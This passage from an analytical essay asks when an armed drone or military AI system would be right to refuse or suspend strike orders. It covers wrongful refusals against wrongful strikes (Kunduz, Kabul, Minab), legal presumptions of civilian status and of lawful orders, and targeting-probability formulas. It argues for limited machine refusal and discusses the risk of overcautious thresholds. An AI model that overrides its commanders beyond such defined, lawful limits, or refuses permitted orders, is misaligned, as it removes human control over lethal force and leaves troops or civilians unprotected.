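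The law would probably have permitted the attack if few civilians were present, because fighters can still be targeted at a funeral. But the rules of engagement apparently did not authorize it, so an armed drone would have been right to refuse to fire. Any harm that resulted from not attacking should be attributed to those rules.

No public account describes what those men did afterwards, so a rough estimate has to start from the insurgency as a whole, which had killed more than 100 American and NATO soldiers in nine months. If the men in the cemetery made up 2% of the insurgency, and allied deaths were proportional to the number of insurgents, killing them would have saved about two allied soldiers over the next nine months. This estimate leaves out the Afghans the men might have killed and the recruits the Taliban might have won with pictures of a bombed funeral.

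The strike on Iran that Trump called off in June 2019 raises a different legal question. Iran had shot down an American surveillance drone, and the targets were radar and missile batteries. Trump said he asked how many people would die, was told 150, and decided that this wasn't proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft (Fortune, 2019). Accounts conflict on how close the attack came. A senior official cited by the United States Institute of Peace said planes were already in the air. Trump said they weren't and that he hadn't given final approval (DW, *Trump called off Iran strikes over potential death toll*, 2019).

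The proportionality rule for attacks counts only harm to civilians, and many of the 150 may have been soldiers. Trump's comparison is closer to a separate rule, which limits how much force a state may use in self-defence. An attack on the batteries could have satisfied the first rule and broken the second. A system that assessed only the target area would have missed a breach of the second rule, because that depended on the purpose of the attack.

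No war followed that summer. In September 2019 an attack that Washington blamed on Iran damaged Saudi oil plants. Strikes in June might have deterred that attack, or they might have provoked something worse. Sparing the batteries probably did little direct harm, because radar sites are easier to find again than a man in hiding. The effect on deterrence could have been much larger in either direction, but there is no way to measure it from this case.

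### What killing a leader achieves

The least certain row in the table is the chance that a leader's death prevents later attacks. Patrick Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012) bears on this by comparing successful and failed attempts on insurgent leaders. After a successful attempt, governments were more likely to defeat the insurgency, and violence was more likely to fall. The comparison is useful here because a failed attempt, like a withheld strike, leaves the leader alive. The match is imperfect, since a failed attempt also warns the target and may kill bystanders.

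Bryan Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists* (2012), found that terrorist groups that lost a leader were more likely to collapse, especially if they were young. Jenna Jordan was more sceptical in *When Heads Roll* (2009). She found that large, old and religious groups tended to survive, and that killing their leaders could even make them last longer.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. A group can outlive its leader and still carry out fewer attacks for a while, sparing people it would otherwise have killed. Replacing a leader also takes time. Kirchofer, in *Targeted Killings and Compellence*, summarizes Byman's view that these killings can disrupt a group but that groups adapt by decentralizing. Kirchofer also discusses a study that used the stock market to gauge the effects of such killings, a measure he doubts. According to the study, attempts on senior political leaders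 greatly increase the motive for retaliation.

Given this evidence, anyone estimating the harm from a refusal can't assume that killing a leader would have ended the group's violence, or that it would have had no effect. Thirty per cent for bin Laden is a guess within a wide range, and a commander of a young, centralized group would justify a higher figure than a politician in an old one. These studies are little help in estimating the value of destroying an ammunition truck, which depends mostly on what the enemy would do with the ammunition and how quickly more would arrive.

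### Strikes that nobody remembers

People remember a withheld strike when the target later kills people. The Commission examined the Kandahar decisions in such detail because of the September 11 attacks. If bin Laden had died of an illness in 2000, hardly anyone outside the CIA would know about those decisions.

Suppose a military withholds 1,000 strikes and ten of the targets go on to kill many people. Investigators look into all ten, but only ten of the other 990 cases become public. Half of the 20 known cases would then have ended in disaster, compared with 1% of all 1,000. Multiplying the average loss in the known cases by the number of refusals would overstate the total loss about fiftyfold, even if every case had been analysed perfectly.

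Publicity can also favour restraint. Trump announced his 2019 decision himself. In October 2023 Israel called off a pre-emptive strike on Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, at the last minute. Gadi Eisenkot, who had argued against the strike in the war cabinet, later said it would have been a "strategic mistake" and would probably have started a regional war, according to ABC 17 News' *An Israeli preemptive strike against Hezbollah was averted*. He had an obvious interest in the decision looking wise. Israel Hayom (2024) cites a report that the planes were waiting in the air when President Biden told Netanyahu to stand down. Netanyahu's office denied that account, according to The Week's *Israeli fighter jets were air-ready to attack Hezbollah in Lebanon* (2023). Israel and Hezbollah still fought a much larger war the next autumn, and it is debatable whether the delay helped.

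Two cases from 2026 are too recent to judge. In June, Israel called off an attack on hundreds of targets in Iran an hour before takeoff, according to its air force commander's letter in Ynet's *IAF chief*. The Standard's *Israeli Air Force chief confirms major strike on Iran called off* reports that the United States and Iran reached a deal within days of the cancellation. In September, Trump reversed an order to join Saudi Arabia in striking the Houthis in Yemen after the military had picked targets, according to Edelson (2026) in *Targets picked, bombs loaded*. If Iran or the Houthis kill many people next year, commentators will call the cancelled strike a missed opportunity.

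The cases most like those an armed drone would face rarely make the news, and nobody holds an inquiry when a targeted truck drives away. A military that wants an accurate figure for the harm caused by wrongful refusals should record every refusal as it happens, with the estimated chances of hitting the target and of finding it again. After a fixed period, it should check what became of each target, including the many that did nothing further. Until such records exist, the estimate should remain a range. Most refusals do little harm because the enemy can replace the target or the military can easily find it again, but a few lead to the loss of hundreds of lives or more.

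## What wrongful strikes have cost

Deaths from strikes that should not have happened are easier to count than deaths that a strike would have prevented, although armed forces tend to undercount the first kind. It is harder to decide whether each strike was wrongful compliance or a mistake. A system that refused only unlawful orders might well have carried out a mistaken strike. In the three American strikes below, US investigators found violations of the law in Kunduz and none in Kabul, and have published nothing on Minab.

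### Kunduz, 2015

In the early hours of 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, a city in northern Afghanistan that the Taliban had seized days earlier. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital and had sent the hospital's coordinates to the US military that week. The attack killed 42 people.

General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, described the errors that November. The aircraft took off more than an hour early to help troops reportedly under fire, and the crew left without a normal briefing or the no-strike list, the military's record of places it must not attack. During the flight, the aircraft became unable to send video or electronic messages. The crew then moved away to avoid what they thought was a missile. From that distance, the aiming system pointed to an open field instead of the intended target,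 a building held by the Taliban. The crew chose the nearest large building that roughly fitted the description. When they flew closer, the system pointed to the right building, but they kept to their choice, even though they had seen no hostile activity there.

A minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the building they were about to hit. Headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody noticed that the hospital was on it. MSF reached an officer at Bagram 12 minutes into the attack. Commanders took another 17 minutes to recognize the mistake, and by then the crew had stopped firing.

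A machine could have prevented this without any legal judgment, since comparing coordinates with a list requires only a fixed rule, but the list would have had to be on board. A designer could make the system refuse to fire whenever the list is missing. That rule would have saved the hospital, but it would also leave troops without support whenever an aircraft hurrying to help them took off without the list.

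US Central Command, which ran American operations in Afghanistan, published its investigation in April 2016. It concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. General Joseph Votel, who headed the command, said this didn't amount to a war crime because that label is typically reserved for intentional acts. The military disciplined 16 people and brought no criminal charges.

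### Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans outside Kabul airport during the evacuation. Three days later US forces were looking for a second attacker, whom intelligence linked to a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. Drones followed one such car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Analysts mistook his errands for preparations for an attack and the water containers he loaded for explosives. A US missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

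Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and called it an honest mistake that broke no law. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before launch, but Said thought viewers would have noticed the child only if they were looking for one. He recommended giving someone the job of challenging the strike team's assumptions. An AI system could do that job if it examined the video itself instead of relying on the analysts' labels.

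Spotting the child might not have been enough to prevent the strike. Suppose a second bomb would have killed 180 people, and the missile would kill ten civilians whether or not the car held a bomb. Firing would then save lives on average if the chance of a bomb was above about 6%. If airport guards could have stopped four out of five car bombs, that threshold rises to 28%. A system that relied on the analysts' confidence in the bomb would probably have rated the strike proportionate even after counting the children. To prevent the strike, it would have had to assign a lower probability than the analysts did to Ahmadi being a bomber.

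### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in the south of the country. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites an independent count of 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which notes that there is no final count.

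The school had once been part of a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls separating it from the rest by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but did so in a system not connected to the main database for developing targets. Staff reviewed the building again in later years without correcting that database. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* reports that Central Command then generated the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

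US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff did much of the target-list work in minutes, when it had once taken hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the Minab site.

An AI system relying on the same database would probably have found no reason to refuse the strike. It would have needed the analyst's note or a recent photograph. Someone with access to either could have paused the strike at any point before launch, and pausing to check a building has little downside because the building will still be there tomorrow. Checking 1,000 targets for an extra ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people.

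A pause would have a greater downside if the target was a person. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had relied on intelligence it failed to verify adequately, which suggested that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This explanation differs from the outdated database entry, but both may be true, since planners could have believed that a commander was inside a building they still thought was military.

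### What AI did at Minab

Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, works with Maven to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets. In March, officials told the newspaper that human error was a more likely cause than new technology.

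By September the account had changed somewhat. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News also reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack on its own.

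These accounts are compatible, because people can rely too heavily on software that works exactly as its makers intended. If the anonymous officials who described over-reliance are right, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked. Nobody has shown publicly whether Maven or Claude put the school on the target list or moved it up, or whether analysts working without them would have caught the error. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon still hadn't released its conclusions by late November, according to ABC Color.

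Palantir has since added a tool that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. One person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the tool had already found some anomalies. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a human for review, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That would be deferral rather than refusal, and it should be enough for a fixed building if the reviewer has time to look. Vals AI has tested how well language models recognise such a site, using images of Minab.

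### Which deaths count as wrongful compliance

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the Minab strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* presents this as evidence of intent to strike a civilian target, but it only rules out a stray missile, because a crew can aim at a school believing it to be a barracks. President Trump's statement in June that "nobody" purposefully attacked the school, even if true, doesn't rebut the charge of recklessness.

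The UN mission's report isn't binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than proof at a criminal trial. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. The disagreement may be partly about law rather than facts, because in 2016 Votel reserved "war crime" for intentional acts, while the mission applied it to recklessness.

The three strikes killed about 208 people. By the American military's own findings, the 42 deaths at Kunduz count as wrongful compliance and the ten in Kabul as the result of a mistaken strike. The 156 deaths at Minab remain in dispute, so the total for wrongful compliance is either 42 or 198. A designer can't wait for the dispute to end, and shouldn't treat a favourable legal finding as proof that a strike did less harm. An estimate of the harm should include both wrongful compliance and mistaken strikes, because the Kabul strike killed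 Ahmadi's children just as the Kunduz strike killed patients.

### Do civilian deaths cause more attacks?

Killing civilians may also endanger the attacker's own troops. Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro (2010) tested this in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*. For Afghanistan, they used 15 months of NATO records, starting in January 2009. They matched districts with similar prior trends in violence, then compared those where international forces harmed civilians with those where they did not. A typical incident, with about two civilian casualties, led to six more violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

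Condra and colleagues concluded from the timing and location of the extra violence that local people wanted revenge and that this produced more fighters over time. Attacks didn't rise almost at once, as they should have if the cause were civilians no longer giving information to NATO forces. Deaths elsewhere in the country didn't raise local violence either, as they might have if Taliban propaganda were responsible.

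They found no similar effect in Iraq, and suggested that different things limit insurgents in different wars. A group short of fighters can launch more attacks when angry relatives join it, but another recruit adds little if the group already has enough fighters and mainly fears informers. This is plausible, but the study didn't directly test which limit applied in which country. Condra and Shapiro's *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) complicated the contrast between the wars. In detailed records from Iraq between 2004 and 2009, killings of civilians by the American-led coalition did predict more insurgent attacks, except in areas of mixed population, while killings of civilians by insurgents predicted fewer attacks, except in Sunni areas. Condra and Shapiro read this as evidence that civilians punish whichever side harms them, partly by deciding whom to inform on.

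Jason Lyall found the opposite pattern in Chechnya. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), he compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages it hadn't, and attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. So civilian deaths do not always cause more attacks, and a military that justified restraint only on that ground would have no reason for restraint where indiscriminate violence reduced attacks.

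The Afghan figure counts attacks, so estimating deaths also requires the share of attacks that kill a soldier. If one attack in 30 killed a soldier, six extra attacks per incident would kill 0.2 soldiers on average, or one for every five incidents. On that assumption, the later harm to the attacker's troops is real but much smaller than the harm to the civilians. None of these studies provides much evidence about Minab, where missiles launched from far away hit a country with its own army and no American occupation to resist.

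### The 2009 directive and the soldiers' complaint

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive that limited air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to be. Commanders could still order these strikes in self-defence when they had no other effective option. McChrystal warned that troops could win battles and still lose the war by alienating the population. The UN counted 828 civilians killed by NATO and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010.

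Many soldiers thought this put them in greater danger. On 8 September 2009 insurgents ambushed American trainers and Afghan troops at the village of Ganjgal. The Americans called repeatedly for artillery and air support, but officers at a distant operations centre turned down requests or were slow to act on them. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later from his wounds. Captain William Swenson, who later received the Medal of Honor for his actions there, complained to investigators that people far from the fighting had second-guessed him.

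The investigators blamed poor leadership at the operations centre. The directive had an exception for troops in this position, but it didn't help them. In August 2010 McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, issued a new version that barred subordinate commanders from adding restrictions without his approval, which suggests some had been doing so. A refusal threshold could become stricter in the same way if each level of command added its own safety margin.

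It is harder to say whether restraint led to many soldiers' deaths overall. American deaths in Afghanistan rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010, but troop numbers roughly tripled and the troops moved into more dangerous districts. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Larry Lewis, 2013), a study for the US Joint Staff, found no apparent rise in friendly casualties from efforts to protect civilians. This is good evidence against a large average increase in casualties, but it doesn't rule out a few battles like Ganjgal, where a refusal probably did lead to deaths.

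### Comparing the two errors

| | Wrongful or mistaken strike | Missed lawful strike |
|---|---|---|
| **Can it be undone?** | No | Often, if attackers can find the target again |
| **Deaths** | Usually few; about 156 at Minab | Usually few or none; occasionally hundreds or thousands |
| **Who bears the harm** | Mostly civilians near the target, and sometimes troops who face revenge attacks | Troops and civilians whom the enemy would have attacked |
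| **Delay before the harm** | None for the direct victims | Anything from seconds to years |

Notorious cases distort estimates of the harm from both wrongful strikes and missed targets. The Minab strike killed about 78 times as many people as there were casualties in the typical Afghan incident, so multiplying its death toll by the expected number of wrongful strikes would be as misleading as treating every missed target as another bin Laden.

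When the military fails to make a strike it should have made, it often has time to correct the error before harm results, but not always. Troops in an ambush may have only minutes. The crew of USS Vincennes also had minutes in 1988 before they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner they mistook for an attacking fighter.

For a particular mission, the evidence allows a rough comparison of expected deaths and of the chance to try again, but it can't establish how many foreign civilians a commander may put at risk to protect one soldier. Suppose a stricter rule saves three villagers a year but results in one soldier's death. Someone who counts all lives equally will accept the rule, but someone who thinks an army owes more to its own troops may not. Casualty figures also can't show whether killing a child by mistake is worse than failing to prevent another child's death.

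These disagreements matter much less when a check has almost no downside. Comparing the gunship's coordinates with the no-strike list at Bagram would have taken seconds, and the attackers could have waited for a new photograph of the building in Minab unless they were targeting a commander inside it. Even an officer who values one American soldier above a hundred foreign civilians has no reason to skip a check that puts no soldier at risk.

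## The legal presumptions in cases of doubt

Two legal presumptions limit how the people setting a refusal threshold can treat any doubt that remains after a target is checked. Attackers must treat a person of doubtful status as a civilian, which favours refusing, but subordinates must normally treat an order as lawful, which favours obeying. A military AI system that can refuse orders is a weapon that also does part of a subordinate's job, so both presumptions apply to the same strike.

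### Three rules in Additional Protocol I

Three provisions of Additional Protocol I deal with doubtful or changing facts:

- Article 50(1) covers people. In case of doubt whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian".
- Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If attackers doubt whether the enemy is using one for military action, they must presume that it isn't.
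- Article 57(2)(b) covers attacks that someone has already ordered or begun. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), part of an Articles of War series on the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, the West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts point out that the rule on objects leaves out means of transport. The presumption covers a school like the one in Minab, but not a water tanker that looks like an ammunition truck. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that doubt can still rule out an attack on objects the presumption does not cover. That seems right, since attackers have to verify every target.

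The dozen people around the ammunition truck raise a different problem. The drone isn't aiming at them, but their status affects whether the civilian harm would be excessive. If software followed article 50(1) literally, it would count all twelve as civilians. If it gave each of them a 50% chance of being a soldier, it would count six. That difference could decide whether the strike is lawful.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack, in article 57(2)(b), is the one closest to refusal. Britain and France both limited it in declarations reproduced in *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a page of the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank. Britain understands the duty to cover only people with "the authority and practical possibility" to stop the attack. France accepts only an obligation to take normal precautions, based on the information the decision-maker has.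 If the enemy jams a drone's radio, the commander keeps the authority to stop the attack but can no longer use it, while the drone could stop but has no authority to do so unless its designers and commanders provide for it. On the British reading, the attack could go ahead without anyone breaching the duty, even though the drone's camera shows a crowd of villagers. A built-in power to suspend would let the drone stop such an attack, and it is easier to justify than a general power to judge orders.

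About 175 states are parties to the protocol. The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists the United States and Iran as having signed but never ratified it, and Israel as a non-party. The treaty therefore bound none of the three main belligerents in the war in which missiles hit the Minab school. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and accept as law. Michael Schmitt, writing in the same Articles of War series, considers both doubt rules customary, but Nasu and Watts call the question unsettled. The American position is clearer for objects than for people. The United States joined a treaty on mines in 1999 that repeats the wording of article 52(3), and its government told the Senate that the rule was already customary for all weapons.

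### How much doubt?

No serious commentator defends a literal reading of article 50(1), which would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained, according to Michael Meier, a US Army adviser on the law of war, in Articles of War. A soldier may feel no doubt, but image-recognition software that outputs well-calibrated probabilities will hardly ever output 100%, so under the literal rule a drone could almost never fire at a person. The diplomats who drafted the protocol in the 1970s did not specify how much doubt was required. Schmitt and Schauss report that the diplomats rejected a proposal from Belgium and Britain to keep the presumption until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that the person was about to commit a hostile act.

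The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets humanitarian law, ties the standard to the certainty that attackers can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. Relevant factors include the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people. On this reading, better equipment increases the certainty required. An attack by a drone that can circle for 20 minutes requires more certainty than one by a soldier under fire, and each improvement in the drone's camera makes a mistake harder to excuse.

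Britain applies the presumption only when "substantial doubt" remains after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available, and says the rule does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. France makes the same reservation about troops but does not use the word "substantial". Both governments qualify this with the phrase "in conformity with other provisions of the Protocol", so a threat to troops wouldn't justify attacking people the commander knows to be civilians. The reservation is also less relevant to an uncrewed aircraft, which has nobody on board to protect, although troops elsewhere may depend on it.

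In July 2023, the Pentagon revised its manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The earlier manual had denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, and had warned that such a presumption might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. Under the revised manual, commanders may still attack despite "some doubt" if they decide in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. Being a man of military age isn't enough to make someone a target.

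Nasu and Watts complained that the new presumption is broader than the treaty's, because it applies even when nobody has any doubt, and asked whether it would make soldiers hesitate. In Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a lawyer with targeting experience objected to having to advise commanders about a presumption without being able to tell them how much certainty overcomes it. This problem is worse for a designer, because software needs a numerical threshold. But the revision probably changed that threshold less than its critics feared. It settled what to do when there is no evidence, so a drone whose camera fails should hold fire by default, but it left open how much evidence is enough to overcome the presumption.

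The best-known judicial test comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. Articles of War's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025) finds that little else about the rule is settled, except that attackers don't need absolute conviction. The Galić court was deciding whether to convict a man of war crimes, so a designer who set a system's threshold for attacking at the edge of what the court would punish would leave no margin for the system's errors.

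Governments often require more certainty than the law does. For counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, the Obama administration in 2013 required "near certainty" that the target was the right one and that no non-combatants would be hurt. American rules of engagement in Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. Neither standard specified a percentage. Schmitt and Schauss stress that these were policies, which a government can tighten or relax without changing the law.

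### Attaching a probability

None of these authorities offers anything like Blackstone's ratio, the English legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Schmitt and Schauss don't offer a threshold either. They argue that the required certainty should vary with the stakes, so that attackers may accept more uncertainty about a more valuable target. They express this as a formula, in which an attack is lawful if

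value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.

The probability of achieving the effect combines the chance that the target is what the attacker thinks it is, the chance that the weapon kills or destroys it, and how far its loss would bring about the effect. The probability of unintended harm is the chance that the target is a civilian multiplied by the chance that the weapon kills them. If the weapon is equally likely to kill the person targeted whether they are a fighter or a civilian, its accuracy cancels out. The comparison is then between the benefit if the attacker is right and the harm if the attacker is wrong, each weighted by its probability.

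Suppose killing an enemy leader would do ten times as much good as killing a civilian would do harm. The formula then allows the attack once the chance that the target is the leader passes 1 in 11, or about 9%, so soldiers could shoot someone who was 90% likely to be a civilian. *Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque, 2012) had already raised this objection to approaches that simply balance military against humanitarian considerations.

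Schmitt and Schauss's formula sets no minimum level of certainty, so an engineer who coded it as written would build a drone that could fire on people who were probably civilians. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying the formula mechanically, and Schmitt would surely reject that result. In 2016 he and two colleagues urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status wherever the preponderance of evidence pointed that way.

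At a minimum, Haque requires a soldier to reasonably believe that the person is a combatant. In his later book, this means that the evidence for the belief must clearly outweigh the evidence against it and be strong enough to support any belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty rises as the target becomes less dangerous. In his example of three armed men, as Schmitt and Schauss summarize it, reasonable belief is enough if the men would otherwise attack a much larger number of people. The soldier must be reasonably confident if they are about to attack a similar number, and reasonably convinced if they pose no immediate threat. Haque's moral reason for raising the standard is that killing is worse than letting die.

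Ferzan (2019), in *Deontological Distinction in War*, would replace belief with the preponderance of the evidence. This is an advantage for software because "more likely than not" translates into a number, unlike "reasonable belief." Ferzan also thinks adding the distinction between killing and letting die above the threshold counts it twice.

The certainty required before an attack can vary with the stakes and still have a floor, and there is a good case for both. The ICRC's list of factors supports varying it, and the revised American manual includes the expected military advantage among the relevant circumstances. A floor makes sense because it is hard to see how an attacker who shoots someone more likely than not to be a civilian has "considered" that person a civilian.

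### A man digging beside a road

Schmitt asks when an attacker may conclude that someone with digging tools near a road is planting a bomb rather than going to work. Suppose a drone films a man digging there at night, ten minutes before a convoy is due. The convoy isn't answering its radio. Past incidents suggest a 60% chance that he is burying a bomb and a 40% chance that he is a farmer clearing a ditch. A bomb would kill two soldiers on average, and killing him now would prevent half of those deaths. Suppose also that the missile won't miss, nobody else is nearby, and every life counts the same.

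Under the formula, firing saves 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 soldiers on average and kills 0.4 farmers, so the drone may fire. Under Haque's account it probably may not, because evidence that splits 60–40 doesn't clearly favor one side.

Two minutes later the man lowers a metal cylinder into the hole and runs a wire from it to a wall. The estimate rises to 90%, and both standards now allow the attack. Then the convoy answers and stops, and soldiers can detain the man and examine the hole. Killing him would now prevent perhaps 0.05 deaths on average, even if he is a bomber.

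| | Chance of a bomb | Soldiers saved by firing | Farmers killed by firing | Schmitt and Schauss | Haque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **He digs** | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | Fire | Hold |
| **He lays a wire** | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | Fire | Fire |
| **The convoy stops** | 90% | 0.045 | 0.1 | Hold | Hold |

All the numbers are invented, and since Haque gives no percentages, the last column is an interpretation. The two standards give different answers only at the start, and after two more minutes of watching they give the same one. A force that treated "reasonable certainty" as a fixed threshold of, say, 85% would get a different answer in the last row. It would fire at a man who no longer threatened anyone, because a fixed threshold takes no account of the convoy.

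### The presumption that orders are lawful

Now suppose that the commander had ordered the drone to fire while the estimate was still 60%.

The US Manual for Courts-Martial, which sets the rules for American military trials, allows a court to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. A subordinate who disobeys such an order does so at their own peril. The inference doesn't extend to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful command can carry the death penalty in wartime. A military judge rules on whether the command was lawful, long after the soldier had to decide whether to obey. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless they knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

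Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, contains a similar test. Superior orders excuse a war crime only if the defendant was legally obliged to obey and didn't know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Article 33 removes an excuse but doesn't create a duty to disobey, which comes from national and customary law.

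National rules differ. Grimal and Pollard contrast the American test of clear unlawfulness with Germany's, under which orders must also respect human dignity and serve a military purpose. Walker-Munro explains in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness* that Australian soldiers may presume an order is lawful if it shows no clear illegality and comes from a superior acting within their professional competence. If the order is ambiguous, soldiers have to ask for clarification.

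A 40% chance of killing a farmer is substantial doubt on almost any reading, so under the civilian presumption the drone should hold fire. But the order isn't manifestly unlawful. A soldier who obeyed it would probably have a defence, and one who refused would risk a court martial. In human armies this conflict between the presumption and the duty to obey stays mostly hidden, because the soldier assumes that the commander has already resolved the doubt. Often the commander has, but a system with its own camera and estimate will sometimes have evidence that the doubt remains.

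### Ways to reconcile them

The simplest solution is to let the system refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, as soldiers do. One reason to excuse soldiers who obey other unlawful orders is that it would be unfair to punish them for a reasonable mistake, which isn't a concern with a drone. But another reason is that commanders often know more than their subordinates, and this is also true when the subordinate is a machine. For example, the commander may have an intercepted phone call in which a man the drone sees digging discusses a bomb.

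The opposite solution is to apply the civilian presumption every time, because legally no order can make an unlawful attack lawful. But a drone that judged only by its own pictures would ignore the phone call and refuse a good order.

A better solution is for the system to presume that the commander dealt properly with the facts known when giving the order, and to apply the civilian presumption to anything that has come to light since. This fits the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, which applies when something "becomes apparent". Each order would need to include a short record of the facts behind it. The order against the ammunition truck mentioned no people, so the twelve people beside it are new information, and the drone should suspend the attack. If the order against the digging man cites the phone call, there is reason to trust the commander's higher estimate. If it cites only the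 drone's own video, the commander has no extra information, and the drone should hold fire.

This division would have helped in Kunduz, where the building didn't match the coordinates in the order, and perhaps in Kabul, where a child appeared on video shortly before launch. It would not have helped in Minab if the system had relied on the planners' outdated database. Officers could also get around it by filling every record with stock phrases, such as "civilian presence considered", so the system should accept only specific facts.

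### Attacks that the law never requires

Humanitarian law forbids some attacks but almost never requires one, so wrongly refusing an order hardly ever breaches it, while wrongly obeying one may be a war crime. This seems to favour refusing whenever there is serious doubt, and Haque concludes that soldiers who can't reach the required certainty must hold their fire.

The counter-argument is that states and commanders have other duties. Human rights law requires states to protect the lives of people under their jurisdiction, and Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires them to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations as far as they can. The British and French declarations rely on the commander's duty to protect troops. These duties rarely require a particular attack, because a commander can usually meet them in another way, such as stopping the convoy.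 But if a missile is seconds from a crowded ship and only the ship's guns can stop it, the duty to protect the people on board comes very close to a duty to fire.

Lawyers reviewing a new weapon can easily miss the problem of wrongful refusals. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use, so a drone that refused every order would pass. An armed force that wants to limit wrongful refusals must write that limit into its own requirements for the system.

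## Killing wrongly and failing to protect

A drone that wrongly obeys an order kills someone, while one that wrongly refuses may leave the enemy free to kill someone it could have saved. Most people think killing is worse, and there are good reasons to give more weight to deaths a drone wrongly causes than to deaths it wrongly fails to prevent. Those reasons are weaker for soldiers than for civilians, weaker still for machines, and don't apply at all in a few missions.

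### Doing harm and allowing it

Philosophers discuss this as the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Fiona Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* (2023) gives the example of Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital soon. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can get past only by pushing it down a slope, where it will crush Victor. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it with his car, but would then reach hospital too late. Bob seems free to drive on in the second version but not to push the boulder in the first, although the same lives are at stake in both.

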